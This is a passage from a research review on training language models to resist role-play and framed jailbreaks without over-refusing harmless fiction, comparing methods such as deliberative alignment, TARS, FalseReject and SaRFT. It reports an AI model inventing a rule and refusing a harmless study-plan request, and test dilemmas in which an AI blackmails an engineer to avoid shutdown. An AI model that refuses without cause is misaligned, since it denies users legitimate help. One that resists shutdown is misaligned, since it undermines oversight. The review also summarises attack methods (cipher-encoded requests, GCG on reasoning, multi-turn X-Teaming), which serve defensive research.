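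After training, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 6.8% of WildJailbreak's framed harmful prompts, down from 70.1%. It complied with 99.4% of the framed harmless ones, compared with 99.2% before. With MAGIC, an earlier method that also trains an attacker and a defender together, the harmful answer rate was 19.8% and compliance with harmless prompts was 96.8%. Llama-3.1-8B's harmful answer rate fell from 65.9% to 11.8%, but its compliance with framed harmless prompts also fell slightly, from 99.2% to 96.0%.

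These are the best results so far for reducing both errors on framed prompts at once, but they probably overstate how well the method works elsewhere. The training and test prompts both came from WildJailbreak, and the classifier that supplied the reward also scored the results. The improvement was smaller against automated attackers not used in training, with GPT-4o as the judge. PAIR's success rate on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 44.4% to 17.8%, and the stronger AutoDAN-Turbo's fell from 75.0% to 42.8%.

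The compliance figures are also hard to compare with those in other papers. Yu and colleagues report that the untrained Llama-3.1-8B complied with 99.2% of WildJailbreak's framed harmless prompts, while Li and colleagues report that the same model refused 12.9% of them. Differences in how the two papers classify replies may explain much of this gap. The change within each experiment is therefore more reliable than the claim that over-refusal is close to zero.

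Longer conversations remain a serious weakness. Yu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B with X-Teaming, an attacker that spreads a harmful request over several turns and tries ten strategies for each request. After training, at least one strategy succeeded on 79.1% of requests, down from 94.9% before. The training used only single-message attacks, so it largely didn't cover role-play that becomes harmful gradually.

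## Teaching reasons instead of covering every framing

The training methods described so far all require someone to choose which framings to include, and no list can be complete. *WildTeaming at Scale* sorted real jailbreak tactics into 5,688 clusters. Those clusters allow about 16 million pairs of tactics, and real attacks often combine more than two. A third view is that developers should teach a model why a reply would be harmful, so that it can judge a framing it has never seen.

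This assumes that models already have the knowledge to judge new cases. Chowdhury and colleagues' role-play results support the assumption, since the models still distinguished harmful from harmless requests when they failed to refuse. *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* tests it differently, by sampling N replies to each unfamiliar attack from a model trained to refuse and keeping the best one. Safety improved significantly as N grew, so the researchers concluded that the model has the knowledge but refusal training doesn't reliably bring it out. This test is generous, because a model with only a 10% chance of replying safely would produce at least one safe reply in ten tries about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10).

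*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* reports that refusal training makes models rely on superficial shortcuts. Training them to reason about each request using written guidelines made them more resistant to unfamiliar attacks.

### Teaching a model the rules themselves

With ordinary preference data, annotators read the guideline, but the model learns only which reply they preferred. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes this as forcing models to "reverse engineer the ideal behavior from examples". OpenAI instead taught the rules directly to its o-series, a family of reasoning models that began with o1:

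1. OpenAI trained a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It gave a reasoning model prompts sorted by type of risk, with the relevant safety rules in the system message. The model wrote out its reasoning, which referred to the rules, and then a reply.
3. A reward model that could also see the rules filtered the results. OpenAI then removed the rules from the prompts.
4. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to reproduce both the reasoning and the reply. Because the rules were no longer in the prompt, the model had to learn to recall them.
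5. Reinforcement learning improved the reasoning further, with rewards from the reward model that could see the rules.

In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a payment method that the police can't trace, disguising the request with a simple letter-substitution cipher and telling the model not to print the decoded text. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the request, identifies the attempted trick, applies the rule against helping people break the law, and refuses. GPT-4 often failed on encoded requests in 2023, which Wei and colleagues attributed to mismatched generalization. A disguise should matter less if the model first identifies what the user wants.

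The same process could help with the novelist's fraud scene. Recalling the rule against actionable instructions could lead a model to write the scene but leave out most of the pitch. A preference pair that compares a refusal with the scripted scene cannot teach that distinction.

In its system card for o1, OpenAI (2024) compared the model with GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
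|---|---:|---:|
| Safe replies: difficult harmful requests | 71.3% | 92% |
| Safe replies: toxic conversations with real users | 94.5% | 98% |
| Harmless requests answered: XSTest | 92.4% | 94% |
| Safe replies: harmful requests with images | 99% | 96% |
| Harmless requests answered: with images | 48% | 96% |

o1 was also safer on four sets of jailbreaks, one of which came from real ChatGPT traffic. But the two models differ in many ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of deliberative alignment. OpenAI also notes that o1 inherited earlier training in refusing harmful requests. The improvement on XSTest amounts to about four of its 250 harmless questions.

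On a harder test, o1 over-refused more than most models. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 models on about 1,100 harmless prompts that look harmful. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, fully answered 87.5% of them, the highest share of any model. o1 answered far fewer than the average non-reasoning model did. Reasoning alone therefore doesn't prevent over-refusal, and XSTest gave too favourable a picture of o1.

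Reasoning can also lead a model to the wrong rule. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help with a study plan for a university application. The model reasons that this would be cheating and refuses, although no such rule exists. Among about 102,000 replies, an automated monitor found 91 in which the model had invented a rule and withheld information because of it. The monitor was used to detect deception, so this count does not estimate how often the model over-refuses.

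Reasoning can also lead models to give harmful answers. Yong and Bach (2026) found in *Self-Jailbreaking* that after training on mathematics or code, reasoning models sometimes justified answering a harmful request by assuming that the user or the situation was harmless. A model could similarly justify writing a complete fraud script by assuming that the user is a novelist.

Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the jailbreaks OpenAI used were mostly designed for models without this training. Attackers will probably develop new ones that target the reasoning.

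### Rewarding safe reasoning

OpenAI did not publish enough detail for others to repeat its training. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) presents an open method called TARS and tests it on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. Unlike OpenAI's training, TARS does not give the model written rules.

The researchers began with light supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek-R1 generated four replies with reasoning for each of 1,000 harmful prompts, and they trained their model on about 3,600 of these examples. The replies didn't have to be perfectly safe, because this stage only had to teach the model to reason in varied ways. When they trained the model longer and at a higher learning rate, it explored less during reinforcement learning and had a worse balance between safety and over-refusal.

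For reinforcement learning, they drew 2,000 prompts from three groups:

- Harmful prompts came from WildJailbreak, another safety dataset, and attacks that the researchers generated against their own model with Rainbow Teaming.
- Ambiguous prompts came from OR-Bench. They sound harmful but are not.
- Ordinary harmless prompts came from a general dataset of instructions.

The reward depended on the prompt. For a harmful one, a moderation tool gave the reply a harm score for each of several topics, and the highest score, s, set the reward:

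reward = 1 if s < 0.1, otherwise 1 − s

For ambiguous and ordinary prompts, a reward model scored how well the reply fulfilled the request. Replies in the wrong format, such as those with no marker at the end of the reasoning, received no reward.

Suppose the novelist's request counts as harmful. A refusal with a harm score of 0.02 and a vivid scene with a score of 0.06 would both get a reward of 1, while a scripted scene with a score of 0.4 would get 0.6. This reward is better for fiction than the one Yu and colleagues used, which ranks a refusal above a safe scene, but it still doesn't favour the scene over the refusal. The tool's topics include violence and hate, so it might also penalise a bloody murder scene more than a fraud script that would work in real life.

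The training needed a mix of prompts. When Kim and colleagues used only harmful prompts, the reward soon levelled off near its maximum, the replies became very short, and the model refused harmless requests too. Adding harmless prompts restored longer reasoning, and ambiguous prompts reduced refusals further without making the model less safe. The researchers also varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%. As it rose, the model became safer but refused more harmless requests. Reasoning made this trade-off less severe but did not remove it.

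The TARS paper compared its method with three alternatives that used the same prompts: supervised fine-tuning with reasoning, DPO with reasoning, and reinforcement learning without reasoning. TARS gave the best balance between resisting attacks and answering XSTest's harmless questions. Reinforcement learning without reasoning came second, ahead of supervised fine-tuning with reasoning, so the training objective mattered as well as the reasoning. The model trained with TARS also had a better balance than Llama-3.1-8B, which is about five times as large.

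Kim and colleagues tested the kind of attack Mowshowitz had in mind, one aimed at the model's reasoning. They used GCG, which searches for a string of characters that pushes a model toward a harmful reply, to target the start of the reasoning. The attack prevented the TARS model from finishing its reasoning properly in 31% of cases. When the reasoning stayed intact, 92.8% of the replies were safe, compared with 82.7% after supervised fine-tuning. When the reasoning was disrupted, the figures were 83.8% and 78.9%. Overall, the TARS model resisted about 90% of these attacks.

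### Explaining a request before answering it

Simpler methods add explanations to the example replies. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 15 base models on 1,800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful prompts from Anthropic's red-team data. In one version, the reply to each harmful prompt was a standard refusal. In two others, a short explanation of the request, written either by the model itself or by GPT-4, came before the refusal.

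After training with GPT-4's explanations, Llama-2-70B answered 96% of XSTest's harmless questions, compared with 64% after training on refusals alone. Either way, it gave harmful answers to at most 1% of plain harmful prompts. Larger models generally benefited more, perhaps because they reason better. Kim and Kim similarly found that models over-refuse less when a rationale comes before the refusal.

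Explanations may partly substitute for harmless prompts chosen to resemble the harmful ones, since this training contained none. But Si and colleagues tested safety only on plain prompts, so their results don't show whether a model that explains each request before answering would recognize a harmful request inside a role-play or explain it as innocent.

They also tried adding explanations to only some of the refusals. When asked how to "kill" (stop) a Python process, Llama-2-7B refused after training without explanations. With explanations in half of the refusals, it advised against killing the process and suggested restarting the computer. With explanations in all of them, it treated the question as one about programming and gave the right command. A test that checked only for refusals would have counted the suggestion to restart as a success.

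*FalseReject* takes the opposite approach, using 15,000 harmless training prompts that look harmful. One model wrote the prompts to seem as dangerous as possible, and another judged whether they were really unsafe. A prompt stayed in the dataset only if at least one of four test models refused it and a final check found it harmless. The example replies describe the safe and unsafe ways to read the request, answer the safe one in detail, and end with a caution.

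Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned several base models on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 examples from *FalseReject*. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. A reply to a harmless prompt counts as acceptable if it answers fully, or if it partly helps and avoids anything unsafe.

| Test | General data only | With *FalseReject* |
|---|---:|---:|
| Acceptable replies to harmless prompts: *FalseReject* | 65.5% | 99.2% |
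| Acceptable replies to harmless prompts: OR-Bench hard subset | 53.3% | 77.5% |
| Safe replies to harmful prompts: SorryBench | 91.8% | 94.7% |
| Successful attacks: GCG | 51.5% | 45.5% |
| Successful attacks: opening of the reply written by the attacker | 33.5% | 27.5% |
| Successful attacks: AutoDAN | 87.0% | 84.5% |

After learning to explain both readings of a suspicious request, the model over-refused far less but remained easy to attack. AutoDAN, which repeatedly modifies a jailbreak prompt, still succeeded 84.5% of the time. Successful attacks fell by between 5 and 12 of the 200 harmful prompts.

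The improvement on harmless prompts is also less impressive than it looks, because partial help counts as a success. Partial help also counts as a success on harmful prompts if it is safe, so a model could score 100% on both by answering everything cautiously. The example replies teach something close to that style. A reply to the novelist in this format would resemble the hedged scene, opening with a discussion of safe and unsafe uses and ending with a warning.

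### Advice, principles and stories

Anthropic has evidence that teaching a model reasons can affect its behaviour in situations very different from the training data. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude behaved in fictional ethical dilemmas, including one in which an AI system could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They measured misbehaviour in these dilemmas, not whether Claude refused requests framed as role-play or fiction, so their results apply to such requests only by analogy.

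They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. For a second version, they told the model to consider its ethical obligations while writing the example replies, then removed those instructions before training, much as OpenAI had removed its rules. Both sets of replies showed good behaviour, but the second set was more likely to explain the reasons for it.

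In a third dataset, the user faced the dilemma instead and asked for advice. Claude gave a careful answer based on Anthropic's constitution.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in test dilemmas |
|---|---:|---:|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, behaviour with reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| More dilemmas with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
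| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of similar dilemmas, with one twenty-eighth of the data. It also improved behaviour on a separate automated audit, whereas training on cases like the test raised the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on such cases can make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

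The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. As the last step in preparing the data, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the reply to fit it better. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AI systems behave well. Together, these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a similar idea, *Model Spec Midtraining*, which teaches models the content of their rules before alignment training. This improved how the alignment training generalised.

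Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the dilemma as the start of a dramatic story and reverted to how AI systems behave in fiction. If safety training applies mainly to the character called Claude, asking the model to role-play another character may weaken the training's effect. Stories about other well-behaved AI systems might then help in a way that refusals written in Claude's voice do not.

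However, training on the constitution did not make models fully adopt the character of Claude. They answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues also used older models and mostly tested dilemmas, so their success does not establish that the same training would work in an unfamiliar role-play.

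### Whether reasons can replace framed prompts

Teaching reasons has not yet removed the need for framed prompts. Up to 800 of the harmful prompts in TARS came from Rainbow Teaming, which is designed to vary the style of attack. Kutasov and colleagues already included jailbreak attempts in their reinforcement learning, and they consider it sensible to train directly against a narrow problem such as a specific jailbreak.

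They also got better results by varying the context around a request. They kept the users' messages the same but added descriptions of tools the model didn't need, along with more complex system messages. Some of these described a situation in which helping with the harmful request would supposedly be acceptable, which is a kind of framing. Behaviour in the dilemmas then improved faster during training, although the dilemmas looked quite different from these prompts. So more varied framings helped even in the research that makes the strongest case for teaching reasons.

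The methods that used little or no framed data have the weakest evidence that they resist framed attacks. Si and colleagues took their harmful prompts from a dataset with a known gap in role-play and did not test role-play attacks. *FalseReject* contains no harmful prompts, and training on it hardly improved resistance to attacks. Its prompt generator also had instructions to avoid fictional framings, so its training data, like OR-Bench, leaves out harmless stories.

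A direct test would train two models to reason about safety, one with role-play prompts and one without, and then compare how often each complies with harmful requests and refuses harmless ones in new role-play. None of TARS, *FalseReject* or *Think Before Refusal* ran this test. TARS came closest by removing the ambiguous prompts, which increased over-refusal even though the model still reasoned before every reply.

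Rules and examples can also work together. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues propose adding cases to the written rules in deliberative alignment, as a court consults earlier decisions as well as the law. A developer could use the vivid and scripted fraud scenes as two such cases and explain why only one is acceptable. The model would learn the reason from a framed example, and the developer would still have to choose which examples to include.

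## What happens to fiction and role-play

Most of the experiments so far measured the side effects of safety training by counting refusals of harmless requests. But training can also make fiction worse without causing any refusals. Suppose the novelist asks again for her scene about a confidence trickster and a retired teacher. A model can fail her in four ways.

| Failure | What the novelist gets | Does a refusal count detect it? |
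|---|---|---|
| Refusing | An apology and no scene | Yes |
| Softening | A trickster who feels guilty and returns the money | No |
| Breaking character | A trickster who stops mid-sentence to warn her about fraud | Only if the interruption reads like a refusal |
| Uniform writing | A competent scene, much like the one every other novelist gets | No |

Preference data could cause any of these. Refusing and softening depend largely on the annotator guideline. Training against one persona can make a model drop others. For example, the model that Gautam and colleagues trained stopped adopting even harmless personas. Annotators who like familiar stories teach the model to write more of them, which a developer would notice only by comparing many stories.

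### How much role-play and fiction people ask for

Estimates of how much people use chat models for role-play differ by a factor of more than a hundred. According to the United Nations University, OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT found that games and role-play made up only 0.4% of messages. Fiction writing made up 1.4% in the same study. ChatGPT users send about 2.5 billion messages a day, so even 0.4% is about 10 million a day.

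*State of AI* (2026) analyses traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Role-play accounted for about 52% of the tokens that open models processed there, compared with 15–20% for programming.

The two studies counted different things. Tokens give more weight to long conversations, and OpenRouter attracts developers and enthusiasts, who are not typical users. *State of AI* also suggests that people choose open models for role-play because these models often have fewer content filters. If so, ChatGPT's low share may partly reflect users who chose other models to play characters such as convincing villains. Proprietary models' share of OpenRouter's role-play traffic fell from roughly 70% in May 2025 to 42% by late that year. However, open models also improved over those months, so refusals may not explain the change.

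The difference between 0.4% and 52% affects how much over-refusal matters to a developer. A model that tends to refuse role-play would inconvenience a small share of ChatGPT's users but could ruin an interactive fiction app built on the same model.

### Villains lose their cunning

In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models play characters of different moral types. They took scenes from an existing collection based on novels and had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the characters into four levels: moral paragons, flawed but good people, egoists and villains. The test set has 200 characters at each level. They gave each model a character profile and a scene, and told it to perform the part as an expert actor.

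Other models then looked for moments when the portrayal did not fit the character, and rated each lapse from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was:

score = 5 − 0.5 × D − 0.1 × M + 0.15 × T

D is the sum of the ratings, M is the worst single rating, and T is the number of turns the character speaks. T compensates for the extra chances to make mistakes in a long scene. A character with six turns and two lapses, rated 3 and 2, would score 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.1.

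The average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The table shows villain scores for eight of the 18 models and settings tested, along with their ranks on Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' replies.

| Model | Villain score | Villain rank | Arena rank |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-4.6 | 2.96 | 1 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.75 | 4 | 1 |
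| o3 | 2.70 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.56 | 10 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 2.54 | 13 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.48 | 16 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.41 | 17 | 36 |
| Qwen3-Max | 2.33 | 18 | 10 |

The models' mistakes often softened the characters, although the results could look more violent. In one scene, a scheming queen tries to talk her way into a rival king's tower. GLM-4.6 wrote a tense battle of wits. Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning turned on, wrote a shouting match in which the queen insults the king and he threatens her. Both characters stay hostile but lose their cunning, and the same habit would ruin the novelist's trickster, who has to be charming.

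Reasoning before replying did not help models play villains. Among models that can reply with or without reasoning, the average villain score was 2.59 without it and 2.57 with it.

### Whether safety training is the cause

Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, which rewards honesty and helpfulness. As evidence, they note that hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness were among the hardest villain traits to portray, and that Claude models, known for strong safety training, rank much lower at playing villains than on Arena.

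But the study compared finished models and did not vary their training, so safety training is only a possible explanation. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max scored below every Claude model, and the study did not measure how much safety training any model received. The trait scores are also less clear than the explanation implies. Paragons described as loyal had an average penalty of 3.43, slightly higher than villains described as manipulative (3.39) or cruel (3.33).

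The largest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists, who are selfish but not necessarily dangerous. This fits a general habit of being nice better than it fits avoidance of harmful content. Villains also made up only 2.6% of portrayals in the source collection. If they are similarly rare in training data, a shortage of examples could explain part of the gap. The judges were also chat models, and may have misjudged villains in the same way as the models they scored.

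*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gets closer to the cause by comparing versions of one model, Ai2's open OLMo 32B, at successive stages of training. The researchers cut off human stories partway through, had each version continue them, and compared the results with the original endings. Of the 3,353 stories, 3,023 came from *The New Yorker* and the rest from writing workshops and a public website.

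A classifier labelled the main emotion of each sentence. In the *New Yorker* stories, about 20% of the human sentences expressed conflict, compared with about 47% for the base model and about 7.5% for the final one. Emotionally neutral sentences rose from about 13% to 45%, compared with 29% in the human text. Expressions of sadness and warmth changed much less after supervised fine-tuning, so post-training did not mute every emotion.

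Good editing might also tone down an overwrought draft. Li and colleagues reject this explanation, partly because, they say, post-training left the emotions further from human levels than in the base model. Their figures contradict this for conflict, which went from 27 points above the human level to 12.5 points below it. Their stronger argument is that the *New Yorker* stories were professionally edited and still contain much more conflict than the final model's.

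This experiment shows that post-training as a whole reduces conflict in fiction, at least for this model. It does not separate the effect of safety examples from that of the rest of the training data. Annotators might have preferred calmer prose for reasons unrelated to safety, or the model might have picked up the tone of the business emails and explanations it trained on.

### Stories become more alike

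Li and colleagues also measured variety. They calculated how far each sentence was in meaning from the previous one, then divided the standard deviation of these jumps by their average. A story that stays on one moment and then jumps to another gets a high score. The final model's average jump was slightly larger than in the human stories (1.167 against 1.133), but its jumps were more alike, with a standard deviation of 0.095 against 0.117. The table shows this ratio for the *New Yorker* stories, along with how much writing style varied from story to story.

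| Text | Unevenness of jumps | Variation in style between stories (human = 1) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human | 0.105 | 1.00 |
| Base model | 0.096 | 6.03 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.089 | 0.84 |
| After DPO | 0.081 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.081 | 0.52 |

Most of the fall in stylistic variety came with supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preference pairs. DPO then removed 42% of the remaining variety, and reinforcement learning changed little. Some of the fall during supervised fine-tuning may come from the prompts, because the base model received only the story while the later versions also received an instruction to continue it.

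The final model also wrote in nearly the same style whatever it was continuing. Human-written *New Yorker* stories differ sharply in style from those on the public website, but the model's continuations of the two were almost indistinguishable. Li and colleagues measured only variety and did not ask readers whether the stories were worse.

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, trace some of the sameness in model-written stories to preference data. They collected 20,000 stories from four current models using five prompts and found that 11 words occur in 88.3% of them. The words include the names Elias and Elara, lighthouses and clockmakers. They are uncommon in published literature and pretraining data, but they appear in preference data that all four models were probably trained on.

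Lighthouse stories are a minority even in the post-training data, where much of the fiction contains adult content or copyrighted characters. Hamilton and Mimno conclude that small datasets can have an outsized effect. Safety training might contribute by steering models away from the more common kinds of story, leaving lighthouse stories, but their study does not establish this.

Annotators' taste is another likely cause. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research that attributes the loss of variety partly to people's preference for familiar text, and other research that finds much of the loss occurs during supervised fine-tuning. Replacing human annotators with models may not help. The paper also cites studies in which model judges agreed poorly with professional writers and one judge preferred typical AI style to less predictable human writing.

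The choice of preference method may matter less. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with DPO and several alternatives, and found that the replies were similarly varied overall. They also cite evidence that preference training can make stories better but less varied. An individual writer might therefore welcome a change that makes everyone's stories more alike.

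Restoring variety afterward is hard. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) tried showing each model all its previous stories before asking for a new one. The new stories repeated the old ones less but were still far more alike than stories written by people.

A developer who adds harmless stories to correct over-refusal could make this problem worse. If a single model writes every preferred story, the model being trained may learn that writer's habits along with the willingness to answer. *WildTeaming at Scale*, for example, used GPT-3.5 to write its training replies. Using several human writers or different models would reduce that risk, although none of these studies tested this.

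### What writers run into

In *Auditing GPT's Content Moderation Guardrails*, Mahomed, Crawford and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to write scripts from summaries of popular television episodes. OpenAI's moderation system flagged nearly 20% of the scripts ChatGPT wrote and almost 70% of the real scripts, including half of those from PG-rated shows. Penn Engineering's *Censoring Creativity* describes one case in which ChatGPT declined to write a *Game of Thrones* episode and displayed a red warning about its usage policies.

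These figures are over two years old, and many of the flags came from a classifier outside the chat model. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found in its tests that violence accounted for 81.5% of the content OpenAI's classifier flagged, including history and news that only mentioned violent events. Developers who get complaints about blocked fiction should therefore check which part of the system blocked it before changing the preference data.

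Writers also object to losing control over their work. In *A Robot Walks into a Bar* (2024), comedians who tried writing with language models complained that they could not get sexually suggestive material, dark humour or offensive jokes from them. One said the model would not write dark comedy because it seemed to think the comedian was suicidal. Another argued that filters were unnecessary because writers discard bad material themselves. This is a good argument about taste, but it does not apply to a user who wants a working fraud script.

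When a tool blocks a request, users may have little recourse. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (2025) reviewed the policies of online AI tools and found that they lacked detail on how to appeal a decision.

Some refusals might help writers, however. In *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2026) had 22 creative writers use a version of GPT-4o that refused ordinary requests, such as writing the start of a story. The aim was to make writers think about when they wanted to rely on AI. Some refusals explained what AI cannot do, some argued that the writer should do the work, and others suggested activities such as visiting a café to collect details for a setting. The refusals' tone could be humorous, romantic or critical.

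Whether a refusal prompted useful reflection depended on the writer's preferences, the stage of the work and the role the writer wanted AI to play. One participant in an earlier round said a refusal was acceptable only if it came with a reasonable explanation. The study collected writers' reactions but did not measure whether their writing improved. Its refusals also had a different purpose from safety refusals, so it offers little reason to tolerate a model that refuses a murder scene by mistake. It does suggest writers may respond better to a refusal that offers an alternative.

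### Training for role-play can weaken refusals

Developers who try to improve role-play face the opposite risk. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately on each of 95 characters. The resulting models' average role-play score rose from 19.62 to 27.32, but the share of AdvBench's harmful requests they refused fell from 98.46% to 74.78%. The title refers to Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, whose playful tone carried over into a harmful answer.

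Refusals fell most in models trained to play villains. The model trained as Freddy Krueger, the killer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused 23.5% of harmful requests, and the one trained as Gaston from *Beauty and the Beast* refused 44.7%, compared with 88.9% for the one trained as Stephen Hawking. The training used ordinary role-play dialogue and was not designed to teach harmful answers.

Zhao and colleagues propose a remedy called Safety-Aware Role-Play Fine-Tuning, or SaRFT. It looks for training examples that could weaken refusals and limits how much the model changes on them:

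1. The original model calculates the probability of each example reply under two different system messages. One describes the character, and the other adds unsafe instructions to that description.
2. SaRFT marks the example as risky if the reply is more likely with the unsafe instructions.
3. The model learns to imitate all the replies, but a penalty keeps its behaviour on the risky examples close to the original model's.

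Zhao and colleagues write the test in step 2 with two scores, each of which compares a probability with π₀, the probability under the original model with no system message:

log[π_unsafe(reply) / π₀(reply)] > log[π_role(reply) / π₀(reply)]

Both sides divide by the same number, so the test only asks whether π_unsafe is larger than π_role. If one of Gaston's boasts has a probability of 0.02 with his description and 0.03 with the unsafe instructions added, SaRFT marks it as risky. It marked about 41% of Gaston's examples and 20% of Hawking's, so villains get more protection. The training objective is then:

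loss = imitation loss + λ · D(model ‖ original), with D calculated only on the risky examples

D is again the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives averages for ten characters. The role-play score measures how much wording a reply shares with a reference reply.

| Model | Training | Role-play score | Harmful requests refused | Jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
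| Llama-3-8B | None | 21.50 | 95.1% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary role-play | 26.62 | 73.0% | 46.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | SaRFT | 26.91 | 87.1% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 18.84 | 94.3% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary role-play | 26.44 | 81.3% | 47.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SaRFT | 26.33 | 92.0% | 54.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 19.91 | 98.1% | 30.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Ordinary role-play | 28.58 | 91.4% | 35.9% |
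| Gemma-2-9B | SaRFT | 28.69 | 95.2% | 39.5% |

SaRFT kept the improvement in role-play and restored more than half of the lost refusals on each model. Much of the recovery in refusals may come from the penalty itself. When the researchers applied it to randomly chosen examples instead of risky ones, Llama still achieved about 70% of the recovery, refusing 82.9% of harmful requests, but its role-play score fell to 25.64. Choosing the risky examples therefore helped with both goals.

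With a method that instead changes how the model picks its words, without further training, Llama refused 94.5% of harmful requests but kept less than half of the role-play improvement. SaRFT reduces this familiar trade-off between safety and role-play.

A fiction app would need to know whether the model refuses harmless requests and how well it plays characters, but the experiment shows neither. Zhao and colleagues did not test harmless requests, so over-refusal may have risen. Sharing words with the reference reply is a poor measure of acting, since a villain could use the same vocabulary and still be too nice.

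### Adjusting caution to the character and the question

In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied villains' share of the training dialogue from 0% to 50%. As that share rose, Llama-3-8B got better at playing characters but did worse on tests of offensiveness and bias.

Removing villains would therefore make a role-playing model safer but duller. Tang and colleagues instead try to make the model cautious only when the combination of character and question is dangerous. For example, a model playing a villain can talk freely about his childhood but should be more careful when a user asks how he builds his bombs.

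In the adaptive method, two reward models score every training reply, one for portrayal and one for safety. The model learns to write suitable values for both scores before it writes the reply, so it can aim for a vivid portrayal in one exchange and a safer one in the next.

Dangerous combinations are rare in the data, so a second stage creates more examples of them. GPT-4 writes typical interactions for each villain, and a program measures how closely a user's question resembles them. The closer the match, the higher the weight w on safety tends to be. The safety target is always the maximum, while the portrayal target depends on w:

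portrayal target = lowest score + 2 × (1 − w) × (highest score − lowest score)

On a scale of 0 to 10, the portrayal target is 4 when w is 0.8 and 10 when w is 0.5. The model generates 20 replies for each example, and those that pass a safety threshold go back into its training data.

| Model | Training | Portrayal | Safety |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Llama-3-8B | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.593 | 0.550 |
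| Llama-3-8B | Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 0.614 | 0.475 |
| Llama-3-8B | Adaptive method | 0.618 | 0.594 |
| Llama-3-8B | Adaptive method + dangerous combinations | 0.633 | 0.649 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.673 | 0.645 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO | 0.684 | 0.597 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Adaptive method | 0.711 | 0.680 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Adaptive method + dangerous combinations | 0.644 | 0.722 |

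The adaptive method improved both portrayal and safety scores on both models, whereas DPO improved portrayal but reduced safety. The extra examples improved both scores on Llama. On Mistral, they lowered the portrayal score below that of ordinary fine-tuning, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the loss as minimal.

The safety scores come from multiple-choice questions, which test whether a model recognises unsafe content more than whether it writes any. In one of the paper's examples, the model also seems to soften a character. A user asks a villain who thrives on chaos whether he feels remorse, and the villain says he does not regret what he does but never targets innocent people for fun. Tang and colleagues present this as the model becoming suitably careful. The user had not asked for anything dangerous, though, and a novelist might think the villain had lost his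 menace.

### The missing experiment

The most direct way to test whether framed preference data harms a model's fiction would be to train one model with such data and another without it, then have readers judge their stories. A search found no such experiment.

The closest match is a study of co-writing, *HarDBench* (Kim, Han and Chang, 2026). They framed harmful requests as unfinished drafts for the model to improve, with refusal as the preferred reply. They added harmless drafts with the same editing instructions, for which help was preferred. They trained mainly with Kahneman-Tversky optimization, a relative of DPO that learns from replies labelled good or bad without needing pairs. They then left out parts of the data and tested the models on four long-form writing benchmarks.

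| Model | Training data | Successful attacks using drafts | Change in writing scores |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B | None | 85.25% | – |
| Mistral-7B | Plain harmful requests instead of drafts | 89.75% | +9.72% |
| Mistral-7B | Harmful drafts only | 0% | −23.86% |
| Mistral-7B | Harmful and harmless drafts | 0% | +4.02% |
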